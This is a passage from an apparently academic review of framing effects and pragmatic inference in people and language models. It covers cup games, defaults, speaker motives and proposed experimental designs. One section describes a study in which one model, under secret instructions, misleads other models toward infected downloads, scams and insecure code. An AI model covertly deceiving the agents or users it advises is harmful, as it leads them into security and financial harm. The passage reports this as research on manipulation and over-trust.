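Gui and Toubia then wrote a prompt saying that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Telling the model this reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error in the predicted purchase rate from 53.2 percentage points to 39.7. The error fell in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. Disclosure also helped after they trained GPT-4o-mini on people's answers about some kinds of products and tested it on others. The error was 13.4 points without disclosure and 11.3 when they disclosed the randomization in both training and testing.

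This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a similar statement would reduce a framing gap. A chooser should respond to a price even when it is random, because two different prices are different facts, while two frames describe the same fact.

The task was also to predict people's choices, and the prompt said that the customer didn't know about the randomization. Someone who doesn't know that the wording of the disease problem was chosen at random has no reason to discount it, so a model that predicts their choices accurately should still show a framing gap.

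The disclosing prompt also differed from the original in other ways. It described the model as an expert in predicting customer behavior, while the original prompt had called it a customer. It also gave the range of prices, from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could work out the regular price by taking the midpoint. Any of these changes could have improved the predictions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

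Some newer models also change unstated facts to fit an experimental condition. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, had models simulate people who read one of two leading statements before a survey question. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked about race, citizenship and other traits that neither statement could have changed, and also about political party and other opinions. The distribution of answers differed between the two statements, including for Gemma 4 31B, so the experiment partly compared different simulated people.

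### When a model recognizes the evidence but doesn't use it

A model may understand that a frame was chosen at random and still be influenced by it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap between understanding and response in how 13 models handled conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had the better record.

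| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The six models are not equally suitable for a coin-toss experiment, but a comprehension question would not reveal the differences. If Qwen3.8-27B kept its framing gap after reading about the coin toss, this would be only weak evidence of evaluative bias, because the model also ignored other information about sources that it could report perfectly. The same result in GPT-6 Sol would be stronger evidence, if that model has a framing gap to begin with.

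The researchers could change how much some models used the records. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts before the choice raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26. Organizing those facts into a structured record and adding a rule about how to weigh them raised it to 64. A coin-toss statement may therefore work better just before the choice than at the start of a long prompt. But a rule to disregard the wording would be a poor test, because a model that obeyed it might also suppress an evaluative bias.

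Small models can even follow a source that the prompt describes as useless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four-option multiple-choice questions and told them how often a predictor was right and which option it had picked. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its pick should have no influence. Without being told the prediction, each model chose the predictor's option 49% of the time. When told that the predictor was 25% accurate, Gemma 4 E2B chose that option 72% of the time and Qwen 3.5 2B chose it 85% of the time. When told that the predictor was never right, they still chose it 73% and 79% of the time.

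Both models responded to a direct denial, becoming less likely to choose an option when a professor thought it was not the answer. They had more trouble using a source's accuracy to decide how much weight to give its answer. A coin-toss statement requires a similar step, because the reader has to work out that a randomly chosen wording carries no message. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the results in the table above suggest that some larger models would do much better.

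### A test for models

An experiment on framing should have the model choose for itself and give it the same role in every condition. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option under both frames, but did so only about half the time when given a persona. When the prompt also named the framing effect, adding the persona reversed the effect. Changing the role along with the coin-toss statement could therefore produce almost any result.

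The role should also be fixed before anyone sees the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 ways researchers could test whether an initial number pulls a model's estimates toward it, with different models, questions and system prompts, and shows that these choices can lead to different conclusions.

A statement about random selection may have effects unrelated to its meaning. It may suggest to the model that the prompt is part of a psychology experiment, and naming the framing effect alone created a gap in gpt-oss-120B. The statement also makes the prompt longer, which can change the size of an effect. *What Counts as Evidence?* found that adding irrelevant text reduced the effect of the order of the reports from 42 points to 16 in Qwen3.5-27B.

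The control text should therefore be as similar as possible. One group could read, "An official chose the font, and a coin toss chose the wording." The other would read, "An official chose the wording, and a coin toss chose the font." The sentences have the same length and mention the same things, but only the first makes the frame uninformative. Before either sentence, the text should explain that both wordings would describe the same facts accurately.

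The experimenter then has to check whether the model understood and believed the statement. In separate conversations, the experimenter could ask the model what determined the wording and how likely the statement is to be true. Following Lin and colleagues, the experimenter could also ask for an estimate of something that a random wording can't reveal, such as the average accuracy in the basketball player's league. If this estimate differs between "made 40%" and "missed 60%" even though a coin toss chose the wording, the model is still drawing an inference from the frame.

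A model that can run code could generate a random number before seeing the scenario, and the result would determine the wording. This should be more convincing than just telling the model that the wording was random, although the model still has to trust the experimenter to follow the result. The experimenter should refer to the wordings as version 1 and version 2, since printing both would show the model both frames.

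Experimenters could also test whether the model can ignore random signals in general. For example, they could tell it that a recruiter draws a circle on the files of players they rate highly and a square on the others. In another condition, a coin toss decides the shape. A model that can ignore random signals should respond to the shape only when it depends on the recruiter's rating. If the model responds just as strongly to random shapes, a framing gap that remains when the wording is chosen at random may reflect a general failure to discount uninformative signals.

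Finally, the experimenter can vary the stated chance that the wording was random, as Guo and colleagues varied the accuracy of their predictor. In the earlier example with a cooperative speaker, the framing gap should fall from 51 points to 38, 25, 13 and then 0 as this chance rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. If the gap instead falls sharply when a coin toss is first mentioned and then stays flat, that would suggest the model is responding to the mention itself.

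A steady decline is better evidence that the model uses the stated chance, but it doesn't reveal what causes any remaining gap. Suppose the gap is 60 points when the official always chooses the wording and 30 when the coin toss always does. The whole 60-point gap may come from inference in a model that gives the statement only a 50% chance of being true. Or half may come from inference and half from evaluative bias in a model that fully believes the statement. Both explanations predict a gap of about 45 points when the stated chance is 50%, so only the model's answer about whether it believes the statement can help distinguish them.

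## Changing the speaker's interests

Giving the speaker a reason to mislead may be a better way to make a frame uninformative than saying that the wording was chosen at random, because most people have dealt with salespeople and rivals but few have had to allow for random wording. Leong and McKenzie took this idea from research on randomness, which shows that people do badly when a researcher asks them to produce a random sequence but do better in a game where any pattern would help their opponent.

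### Helpful, indifferent and opposed speakers

A listener can take a helpful speaker's frame as evidence of what the speaker thinks. If a fellow recruiter says that a basketball player "missed 60%" of his shots, the recruiter probably thinks the player shoots badly.

An indifferent speaker gains nothing from what the listener concludes, but their wording can still be informative. For example, a clerk who fills in players' records without knowing who will read them may, out of habit, write "missed" more often about poor shooters. Information leakage requires only a habit like this, so the listener should still respond to the frame. There is no implicature, because the clerk doesn't intend to convey anything about the player beyond the figure.

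An opposed speaker gains when the listener is wrong. Suppose the speaker describes a cup of water by how full or how empty it is, and the listener guesses whether it is fuller or emptier than a hidden cup. Each answer is correct half the time. Let a be how often the speaker uses the "full" wording when the described cup is the fuller one, and b how often the speaker uses it when that cup is the emptier one. A listener who knows both rates and makes the best use of the frame is right with probability

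(1 + |a − b|) / 2

With rates of 80% and 30%, the listener is right 75% of the time, and swapping the rates doesn't change this. The listener's accuracy falls to 50% only when the two rates, a and b, are equal. The speaker can make them equal by flipping a coin or by saying "full" every time.

When the speaker wants the listener to guess wrong, the listener can't safely rely on a fixed reading of "full". If the listener always guessed "fuller" after hearing it, the speaker would say "full" when the cup was the emptier one, and if the listener always guessed "emptier", the speaker would go back to saying "full" for the fuller one. A reversed meaning can therefore last only while one of them fails to notice what the other is doing.

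Most self-interested speakers are more like the seller described earlier than like an opponent. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2013) analyzes a similar problem with defaults, which are options that take effect unless the chooser opts out. It proves that if the person setting the default cares little enough about the chooser's welfare, defaults carry no information in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy. If one default persuaded people more than another, a selfish setter would always use it, so people would have no reason to be persuaded by it.

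### A game with two cups

Leong and McKenzie's Study 3 turned the problem of the cups into a game for 146 students at the University of California San Diego. The students played in 73 pairs, linked by computer, and each kept the role of speaker or listener throughout. A trial went as follows:

1. The speaker saw the target cup and the hidden cup, then chose between two messages describing the target cup, one in terms of how full it was and the other in terms of how empty it was.
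2. The listener, who saw only the message, completed the sentence "The target cup is ___ than the hidden cup" with "fuller" or "emptier".
3. Both players saw whether the guess was right.

After two practice trials, each pair played 16 trials in which both players earned a point if the listener guessed correctly. In the next 16, the listener still earned a point for a correct guess, but the speaker earned one if the listener guessed wrong. The target cup was the fuller one in half the trials of each block.

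Since the two answers were equally common, what a listener should believe can be calculated from the speakers' rates alone with Bayes' rule. With shared interests, speakers used "full" in 76% of trials when the target cup was fuller and 27% when it was emptier, and "empty" in the rest. After hearing "full", a listener should put the chance that the target cup is fuller at 76 / (76 + 27), or 74%. After "empty", the chance is 24 / (24 + 73), or 25%.

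| Interests | Speakers used "full" when target was fuller / emptier | Chance target is fuller after "full" / "empty", by Bayes' rule | Listeners guessed "fuller" after "full" / "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 76% / 27% | 74% / 25% | 76% / 33% |
| Opposed | 58% / 60% | 49% / 51% | 51% / 50% |

When speakers and listeners had opposed interests, speakers still preferred "full" overall, but they used it about equally often for both kinds of cup. Their choice of frame therefore carried almost no information, and listeners stopped responding to it. The listeners' framing gap fell from 43 points to 1.

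The match between the last two columns is less impressive than it looks, because a listener who thinks there is a 74% chance that the target cup is fuller should guess "fuller" every time, not 74% of the time. The averages also don't show how individual pairs behaved. With shared interests, speakers followed ordinary usage in 75% of trials and listeners did so in 71%. If their choices had been independent, about 60% of guesses would have been right, but 77.6% were, and 24 of the 73 listeners got all 16 right. The published figures imply that both players followed ordinary usage in about 62% of trials and both reversed it in about 16%. Some pairs had probably used the feedback to settle on a private code.

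In a follow-up with 49 new pairs, the players had shared interests, but listeners now completed the sentence "The hidden cup is ___ than the target cup". Pairs used the reversed code and the ordinary one equally often, in 40% of trials each. With the new question, a listener who simply answers "full" with "fuller" is using the reversed code. Some of the original framing gap may therefore have come from listeners matching the word in their answer to the word in the message, rather than from everyday inference about cups.

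Even with opposed interests, listeners were right 54.3% of the time, although the average speaker revealed nothing. Some speakers may have followed patterns that their partners noticed. Listeners may also have kept track of previous answers, since each block contained eight of each answer.

### What the game leaves open

Every pair played the opposed trials second, so fatigue could have contributed to the result. A bored listener who guesses carelessly produces the same 50% as one who deliberately ignores the frame. But listeners had also just spent 16 trials learning that the frame was useful, and they would have had to overcome that lesson to ignore it.

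The feedback matters more, because a listener could have noticed that guesses based on the frame kept failing and stopped relying on the frame without thinking about the speaker's motives. The first guess after the rules changed would be the best evidence, because the listener would know about the new incentives but would not yet have had any feedback under them.

The game also had no neutral speaker, so it can't show whether listeners were reacting to opposition or only to the loss of a helpful partner. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) used a fuller set of speakers in a different task. People guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by a helpful provider, one who chose at random, or one of two who could mislead but not lie. A cup game with a similar range of speakers could compare an opponent with a speaker who chooses at random,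 and the random speaker with one who has no stake in the guess.

Finally, listeners were guessing a fact, not expressing a preference. Neither "full" nor "empty" is obviously good or bad in this game, so evaluative bias had little chance to appear. Someone might fully understand that a rival's choice of the wording "10% chance of losing" gives no information about a gamble, and still be put off by the word "losing". *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie's earlier presentation of the experiment, suggests that policies based on framing may not work when policymakers' interests conflict with the public's. The game doesn't test whether people's preferences would stop responding to the wording, so it can't establish this.

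### Competition and limited choice

Ghasemi and colleagues tested framing effects on preferences in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants in total. They give the example of a gamble described as having a "90% chance of winning" or a "10% chance of losing". A listener might hear the first wording as advice to take the risk.

Making the speaker compete with the listener consistently reduced the framing effect, whether the same people experienced both competition and collaboration or different people experienced each. The comparison between different people is particularly useful because it avoids the main problem with the cup game's fixed order. Participants were also stating preferences, so the reduction wasn't limited to guesses about facts. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced the effect only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both a speaker who could choose and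 one who couldn't.

That pattern fits the vignette studies in which Leong and McKenzie found that a random choice or a torn label did not detectably reduce the framing effect. Each of their participants saw only one kind of speaker, and so may never have considered whether the speaker was free to choose. Someone who read about both a constrained speaker and a free one could hardly miss the difference. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that competition prompts people to reason about the speaker more readily than limits on the speaker's choice do.

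Distrust could also explain the pattern, because a competitor gives people a reason to doubt even the numbers, while a speaker with a torn label does not.

### Defaults set by a selfish partner

Altmann and colleagues' laboratory experiment on defaults avoids some of the problems with the cup game. Half of the 288 participants set defaults and half made choices, over 50 rounds. The chooser saw two or five of nine cards and had to say whether more of the nine were red or black. The setter received a hint that was right 80% of the time, then selected "red" or "black" as the default. The chooser could accept the default or opt out with a click.

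Choosers always earned money for correct answers. In one group, setters did too. In another, setters earned money only when the chooser answered "red", whatever the cards were. A third group contained equal numbers of both kinds of setter, and choosers didn't know which kind they had.

| Setters' interests | Default matched the setter's hint | Chooser accepted the default |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the chooser | 98% | 90% |
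| Half shared, half selfish | 75% | 74% |
| Selfish | 56% | 58% |

Each person took part in only one group, and the differences between the groups appeared in the first few rounds, so practice and feedback can't explain most of these differences. People seem to have worked out from the incentives how useful a default was.

Selfish setters were slightly more truthful than the theory predicts. Those who scored higher on a personality test of honesty and humility were more likely to report a "black" hint truthfully, while scores on a reasoning test made no detectable difference. In framing experiments, a speaker paid to mislead may likewise be reluctant to do so, and a listener may reasonably expect that reluctance.

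A selfish setter's "black" default was also much more informative than a "red" one. Selfish setters chose "red" 98.6% of the time after a "red" hint and 93.4% of the time overall. If the two hints were equally common, they chose "red" about 88% of the time after a "black" hint. A "red" default therefore gave almost no information about the hint, but when a selfish setter chose "black", the hint had been "black" about 89% of the time. The seller's frames in the earlier example had the same asymmetry.

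According to the theory, choosers whose own cards were right 69% or 77% of the time should almost never have accepted a selfish setter's default that contradicted their cards, but they did so about 20% of the time. Altmann and colleagues judge that people with this middling level of information followed selfish defaults too often and earned somewhat less as a result.

Unlike a frame, a default can save people effort, and some may accept it for that reason alone. *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), the published version of the research, adds an experiment in which people were more likely to follow defaults than to accept equally informative advice. So the information a default conveys doesn't fully explain its effect, and the same may be true of frames.

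### Whether models notice a speaker's motives

Language models can adjust for a speaker's motives, at least when the prompt makes those motives clear. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, using three experiments, mostly on models from around the time of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is relevant because it had a 41-point framing gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios.

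In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both sides of a game about counting colored circles. The second player made an initial estimate, then saw a number from the first player. This number was either advice written for the second player or the first player's own answer, which the second player had secretly observed. Both models moved their estimates further toward the secretly observed answer than toward the advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it, and this difference was larger than in people.

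But the models were easily influenced overall. When they reasoned in writing before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number in three of the four combinations of model and source. People in the original version moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after secretly observing the answer.

The second experiment was about recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. It compared models with a formal account of how a listener should treat advice. In this account, the speaker weighs two rewards:

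joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The parameter λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker tends to recommend whatever would bring the highest joint reward if a trusting listener followed the advice. A vigilant listener infers the product's likely quality from the recommendation.

For example, suppose a bad product would lose the listener 10 points and earn the speaker a commission of 50. With λ at 0.9, recommending it brings the speaker a joint reward of −9 + 5, or −4, so the speaker would rather say nothing. With λ at 0.5, the joint reward is −5 + 25, or 20, so the speaker recommends it. A recommendation is therefore good evidence of quality when λ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5. If the commission rises to 100, even a speaker with λ at 0.9 gains slightly from recommending a bad product.

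Each model rated products recommended by 16 speakers, who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy the speakers and how attractive their incentives were. Wu and colleagues used these ratings to calculate how the model should have rated the products, then compared the results with its actual product ratings. The average correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

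The reasoning models did worse, with averages of 0.71 for o1, 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation. This difference is another reason to keep the model's role fixed across conditions.

These correlations measure how sensibly a model ranks speakers, but they don't measure whether it gives each speaker's claims the right weight. A model that gave every speaker's claims too much weight, but gave slightly less to those of selfish speakers, could still get a high correlation. The tested model rated all 16 speakers in a single conversation, which made the differences between them obvious.

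The third experiment used excerpts from 300 real YouTube sponsorships, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but only to 0.31 at most. The models also tracked motives better in the shortest transcripts than in the longest. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because a transcript contains information about the product that the formal account leaves out. Still, a model that responds to a speaker's interests in a three-sentence scenario may overlook them in a long document.

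### Good judgment and too much trust

Newer models can recognize bad advice and still follow it. The October 2026 version of *Under the Influence* tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave advice under secret instructions to help or to mislead.

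Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered this by 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. The researchers then asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1, for an action that defeats the task's purpose, to 1, for the best possible step. On average, the models rated the misleading adviser's recommendations −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54.

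The study concludes that the models could assess the adviser's intentions but were too trusting. But it directly measured only their assessment of the recommended action, and a model can recognize that a download looks dangerous without forming any view of why someone recommended it. Still, as in the experiment on conflicting reports, the models' stated judgments predicted their actions poorly.

The prompt described the advice only as a suggestion from outside, without stating the adviser's interests. In another condition, the prompt warned that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and told the model to follow it only if it seemed right. This recovered 18 points under misleading advice but lost 16 points under helpful advice. The warning seems to have made the models less likely to follow advice in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

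A framing experiment could go wrong in the same way. These studies suggest that a model told about a conflict of interest might give less weight to the whole message. None of them varied gain and loss wording, so they don't show whether a model would discount an opposed speaker's frame.

### Discounting the frame or distrusting the message

Distrust can shrink a framing gap even if the reader never thinks about the choice of frame. Suppose a helpful speaker's wording produces a gap of 30 points. If the reader two-thirds of the time ignores everything said by a speaker with opposing interests, the gap falls to 10. It also falls to 10 if the reader believes every number but gives the frame only a third of its usual weight.

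Even when both wordings are guaranteed to be true, readers may have reason to be careful. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A reader used to such omissions may suspect that a speaker with opposing interests has hidden something important. The experimenter should therefore also fix which facts the speaker reports, so that the speaker chooses only the wording.

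In a basketball version, the model could be a recruiter reading a report by a scout. The league would check every figure and require every report to give the player's shooting percentage, so the scout would choose only between writing "made 40%" and "missed 60%". In one condition, the scout would work for the model's team. In another, the scout would work for a rival that benefits if the model misjudges the player.

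To measure distrust, the experimenter can add unframed reports from the same two scouts. The league requires these reports to state both makes and misses, as in "he made 40 of every 100 shots and missed 60", and picks the order at random. Some describe a player who made 40 of every 100 shots, and others a player who made 55. The difference in how often the model signs the two players measures how much it relies on the scout's figures. The table gives invented results for the two explanations, in percentage points.

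| Measure | Own scout | Rival scout, if the model discounts the frame | Rival scout, if the model distrusts the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing gap ("made 40%" minus "missed 60%") | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of better shooting, both halves stated | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Framing gap divided by effect of better shooting | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The effect of better shooting can distinguish between the explanations, while the framing gap alone can't. If both effects shrink but the framing gap shrinks by a larger share, both explanations are probably partly right. The experiment should use players whom the model signs about half the time, because signing rates near 0% or 100% would distort the comparison.

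Experimenters also need a speaker whose interest is unrelated to the choice. In one prompt, the scout could earn a bonus if the model signs the player. In another, the scout could earn the same bonus if the team sells more season tickets that week. Both prompts mention a bonus, but only the first gives the scout a reason to slant the wording. If the gap shrinks equally in both, the model is reacting to the mention of a bonus rather than to what the bonus implies about the frame. When the speaker is a rival, the control could be someone who competes with the recruiter in a chess tournament but has no stake in the player.

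### Interests that point in a known direction

A scout who profits from a signing is a seller, and the gap between frames is by itself a poor measure of how a reader responds to a seller. In the earlier example, the buyer's belief that the item was better rose by only 1 point after the seller's positive frame and fell by 17 after the negative one. A speaker with the opposite aim, such as an agent for a competing player, would use the negative frame nearly every time. If this speaker's rates of using each frame mirror the seller's, the buyer's belief rises by 17 points after a positive frame and falls by 1 after a negative one. The gap is 18 points in both cases, even though the speakers have opposite aims.

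The experimenter should therefore compare each frame separately with the version that states both halves. A reader who understands the speaker's interest should respond strongly to wording that goes against it and hardly at all to wording that serves it. General distrust would weaken both responses regardless of the speaker's interest, while evaluative bias would leave both unchanged. A reader might also resist whichever option the speaker profits from, but this would shift the choice rates under all three wordings in the same direction.

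Giving the speaker a stake in one option suits the disease problem better than making the speaker an opponent. The two programs have the same expected outcome, so neither choice is a mistake that an opponent could profit from. An official can still have a stake in one program, for instance because the official's department would run it. If readers take "200 people will be saved" as a recommendation of the sure option, they should discount it when the department would run that option and give it more weight when the department would run the gamble. It isn't yet clear that people or models infer such a recommendation when both options are worded as gains, so a null result could mean only that there was no recommendation to discount.

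### Speakers who aren't addressing the reader

Another control could adapt the secretly observed answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment by having the model read a note that the rival scout never meant anyone else to see. The scout would be as hostile as before but would have had no reason to choose the wording strategically. A model that discounts frames because opponents use them strategically should respond to "missed 60%" in the note about as much as it does in a report from its own team's scout. A model that distrusts rivals in general should discount the note too.

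An indifferent speaker can also separate implicature from leakage. The league's clerk could record the player's shooting in whatever words come naturally, without knowing that a recruiter will read them. If the gap is the same for the clerk as for a helpful scout, it doesn't depend on treating the wording as a deliberate message. If the gap is much smaller for the clerk, the speaker's intention matters. If the gap is the same whether the clerk or a coin toss chose the wording, the model may not have learned, or may not use, how speakers habitually choose words, which is what makes an indifferent speaker's wording informative.

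With models, the experimenter can run each condition in a separate conversation, which removes the fixed order and the feedback that complicate the cup game. Another set of conversations could include the results of 16 earlier rounds with the same speaker. If a rival's frame affects the model's answers only when those results are absent, the model has learned from the speaker's record. If the frame has no effect even without the results, the stated interests were enough to make the model disregard it.

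## Measuring what a reader infers from the wording

Experimenters can test whether a reader responds to how the words were chosen by randomizing the wording or attributing it to a hostile speaker, like the competitors in the experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues. These methods don't measure what the reader concludes from the words, or explain any gap that remains between frames. To learn more, experimenters can measure what the reader concludes from each frame, then test whether that conclusion is enough to produce the choice.

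For McKenzie and colleagues, information leakage explains a framing effect only if the facts that lead speakers to pick a frame also justify what listeners do when they hear it. Researchers can't establish this by inspecting the two wordings, so they have to study both speakers and listeners.

### Half full and half empty

In *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals*, McKenzie and Nelson (2003) found that people describing a cup filled to the halfway mark were more likely to call it half empty if it had started full than if it had started empty. People were also more likely to describe a medical treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was above a reference point.

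Listeners read about Mary, who briefly left her kitchen table and returned to find the contents of her glass changed. She described the glass as, for example, "half full", and listeners said whether it had probably been full or empty before. Sher and McKenzie used the same wordings in their pouring task, where people started with one full cup and one empty cup. The half-full and half-empty requests described earlier were one of three pairs.

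| Wording | Listeners who said Mary's glass had been full | People who set down the cup that had started full |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter full | 35% | 7% |
| Three-quarters empty | 94% | 29% |
| Half full | 50% | 46% |
| Half empty | 80% | 69% |
| Three-quarters full | 56% | 60% |
| A quarter empty | 79% | 70% |

In every pair, the "empty" wording made people more likely to pick the full starting point, although neither difference in the last pair was statistically significant. Effort also affected the pouring results. Only 7% of people asked for a quarter-full cup set down the one that had started full, probably because it is easier to pour a little water into the empty cup than to pour most of the water out of the full one. But a three-quarters-empty cup requires the same amount of pouring, so effort can't explain the 22-point difference between those two requests.

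The answers about Mary's half-full glass suggest that listeners already leaned toward thinking the glass had been full, perhaps because people usually fill a glass and then drink from it. The two frames can't both be evidence for the same conclusion, so if one raises a listener's belief, the other should lower it. Someone who starts at 50% and moves to 80% after "half empty" should move below 50% after "half full". The listeners were at 50% after "half full", so they probably started higher. This is only suggestive, because the table gives shares of people rather than degrees of belief. With a language model, an experimenter can ask for a probability and get the starting belief from a neutral description, such as "the water reaches the halfway line".

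A reference point can be something other than an earlier state. In Sher and McKenzie's die experiment, the number of black and white sides set the reference point, because participants didn't know that the researchers had weighted the dice.

The evidence that frames also reveal a speaker's attitude is harder to interpret. Sher and McKenzie described the brilliant research team's successes as revolutionary and its failures as valiant, while the hopeless team failed at simple problems. People may have reported the brilliant team's successes because those successes were clearer, not because they admired the team. A cleaner experiment would keep the projects the same and change only the speaker's opinion of the team.

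### Passing on an inference without the frame

A frame could affect both what people infer and how they judge without the inference influencing the judgment. Müller-Trede, Leong and colleagues (2017) split the usual task between two groups of people to test whether the inference influences the judgment, in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*.

1. The first group read that a high-school basketball player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and estimated how a typical player performs.
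2. Each person in the second group received one of these estimates, along with the player's full record of 40% made and 60% missed. The estimate for the typical player also gave both percentages.
3. The second group rated how valuable the player would be to a college team.

The second group's ratings differed according to which frame the first group had read, even though nobody in the second group saw a one-sided frame. The better they thought a typical player was, the less they valued this player.

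Evaluative bias can't explain the second group's ratings, because everyone in it read both "made" and "missed". *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, by Kreiner and Gamliel, contrasts an account based on associations with one based on attention, in which people judge "75% success" favorably because they focus on the successes and overlook the failures. The attention account can't explain the second group's ratings either, because the group was shown both halves of the record.

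So the inference is enough to produce a framing effect, but this doesn't prove that it causes ordinary framing effects. The first group may have thought about typical players only because the researchers asked. The scenario also called the player's performance "quite unusual", so readers knew that he was far from average but not in which direction. This gave them a reason to use the frame to work out the direction, and they might infer less from a description without those words.

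In the second experiment, participants read that a high-school basketball player "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, then judged how valuable he would be to an NBA team. They also read about a treatment after which 85% of patients survive at least five years or 15% die within five years. Participants who knew more about basketball were less affected by the frame, but only when judging the player, so they were not harder to influence in general.

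Even so, the frame had some effect on knowledgeable participants. They may have taken it as a recommendation, or assumed that the speaker was comparing the player with someone other than a typical NBA player. Some evaluative bias could also remain. The effect may also have been smaller among experts because making 60% of free throws is a poor record by NBA standards. If they rated the player near the bottom of the scale under both wordings, they had little room to show a framing effect.

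### Which frame a model chooses

A production test puts the model in the speaker's position. The experimenter gives it a player's full record and a typical player's record, then asks for a one-sentence report that states either the percentage made or the percentage missed. The player always makes 50 of every 100 shots, but the typical player makes 40 in some conversations and 60 in others. If the model writes "made" more often when the typical player makes 40 than when the typical player makes 60, its choice of frame depends on the reference point.

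The even split matters because speakers also tend to mention whichever component is larger. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, distinguish this tendency from a tendency to mention whatever has increased. A model that writes "missed 60%" may just be reporting the bigger number. If speakers usually do this, a listener should also infer less from "missed 60%" than from "made 40%", because "missed 60%" is the ordinary way to describe this player.

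The results also show how much a listener should infer. Suppose the model writes "made" in 70% of its reports on players who are better than typical and 40% of its reports on those who are worse. By Bayes' rule, a listener who starts with even odds should put the chance that the player is better than typical at 64% after "made" (70 / 110) and 33% after "missed" (30 / 90). If the same model, as a listener, gives 90% and 10%, it is inferring more than its own word choices justify. If the model's inferences assume that people wrote the reports, the proper standard is how people word them, so the experimenter should ideally run the production test on people too.

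The experimenter shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its wording. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, asked whether people deliberately choose "half full" or "half empty" by comparing the water with its earlier level, the reference point. People don't always notice that the reference point has influenced their wording, and a model may not report the influence either.

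A production test also doesn't measure how the model interprets wording. A model trained to write positively might always write "made" and still correctly interpret what a human scout means by "missed".

### Asking what the model believes

The experimenter should ask a belief question in a separate conversation, as with the questions about how a model interprets "200". The experimenter shows the model one frame and asks for an estimate instead of a choice. In the basketball example, the question could be, "Out of 100 shots, how many does a typical player make, and how many does he miss?" Asking for both numbers is better than asking whether the player is good or bad, because a model could answer "bad" by matching the tone of "missed".

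The experimenter should ask the model separate questions about the writer's opinion and its own. A reader may recognize that "missed 60%" implies a poor player but reject the implication. That reader would report that the writer's opinion changes with the wording, but their own belief would stay the same and so could not explain a framing effect.

When asked about facts that a prompt leaves unstated, models adjust their answers to fit the prompt. Gui and Toubia found, for example, that GPT-4o-mini's estimates of other prices rose with the stated price. But the model may produce such an estimate only because it is asked for one, and may infer nothing about other prices when it only has to choose.

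In an unpublished experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants rated how fatty some beef was compared with other beef on the market, once after reading "85% lean" and once after reading "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then showed everyone both versions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but only 15% of participants changed an answer. After reading arguments for and against treating the labels alike, only 2% did. Many people therefore stand by what they infer from a label, so the difference is hard to dismiss as a slip. This doesn't prove that the inference would affect what they buy.

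Open-ended questions about reasons are even harder to interpret. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had people list arguments about a version of the disease problem. People listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often when they read the gain wording than when they read the loss wording. These differences statistically accounted for the framing effect, and changing the order in which people considered the arguments weakened it. None of this requires an inference about the speaker. The word "saved" may bring the survivors to mind, as it could for someone with incomplete preferences. A model's written reasons might also predict its choices without any such inference, so an estimate of a specific fact is better evidence of pragmatic inference.

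Experimenters could avoid asking for beliefs by adapting the pouring task for a model that acts in a simulated environment. The model would control two water tanks, one full and one empty, and receive an instruction to leave "a half-empty tank" or "a half-full tank" at the gate. Once it had pumped half the water from the full tank into the empty one, either tank would satisfy the instruction. If its choice of tank depends on the wording, the model is using the frame without having been asked to make an inference.

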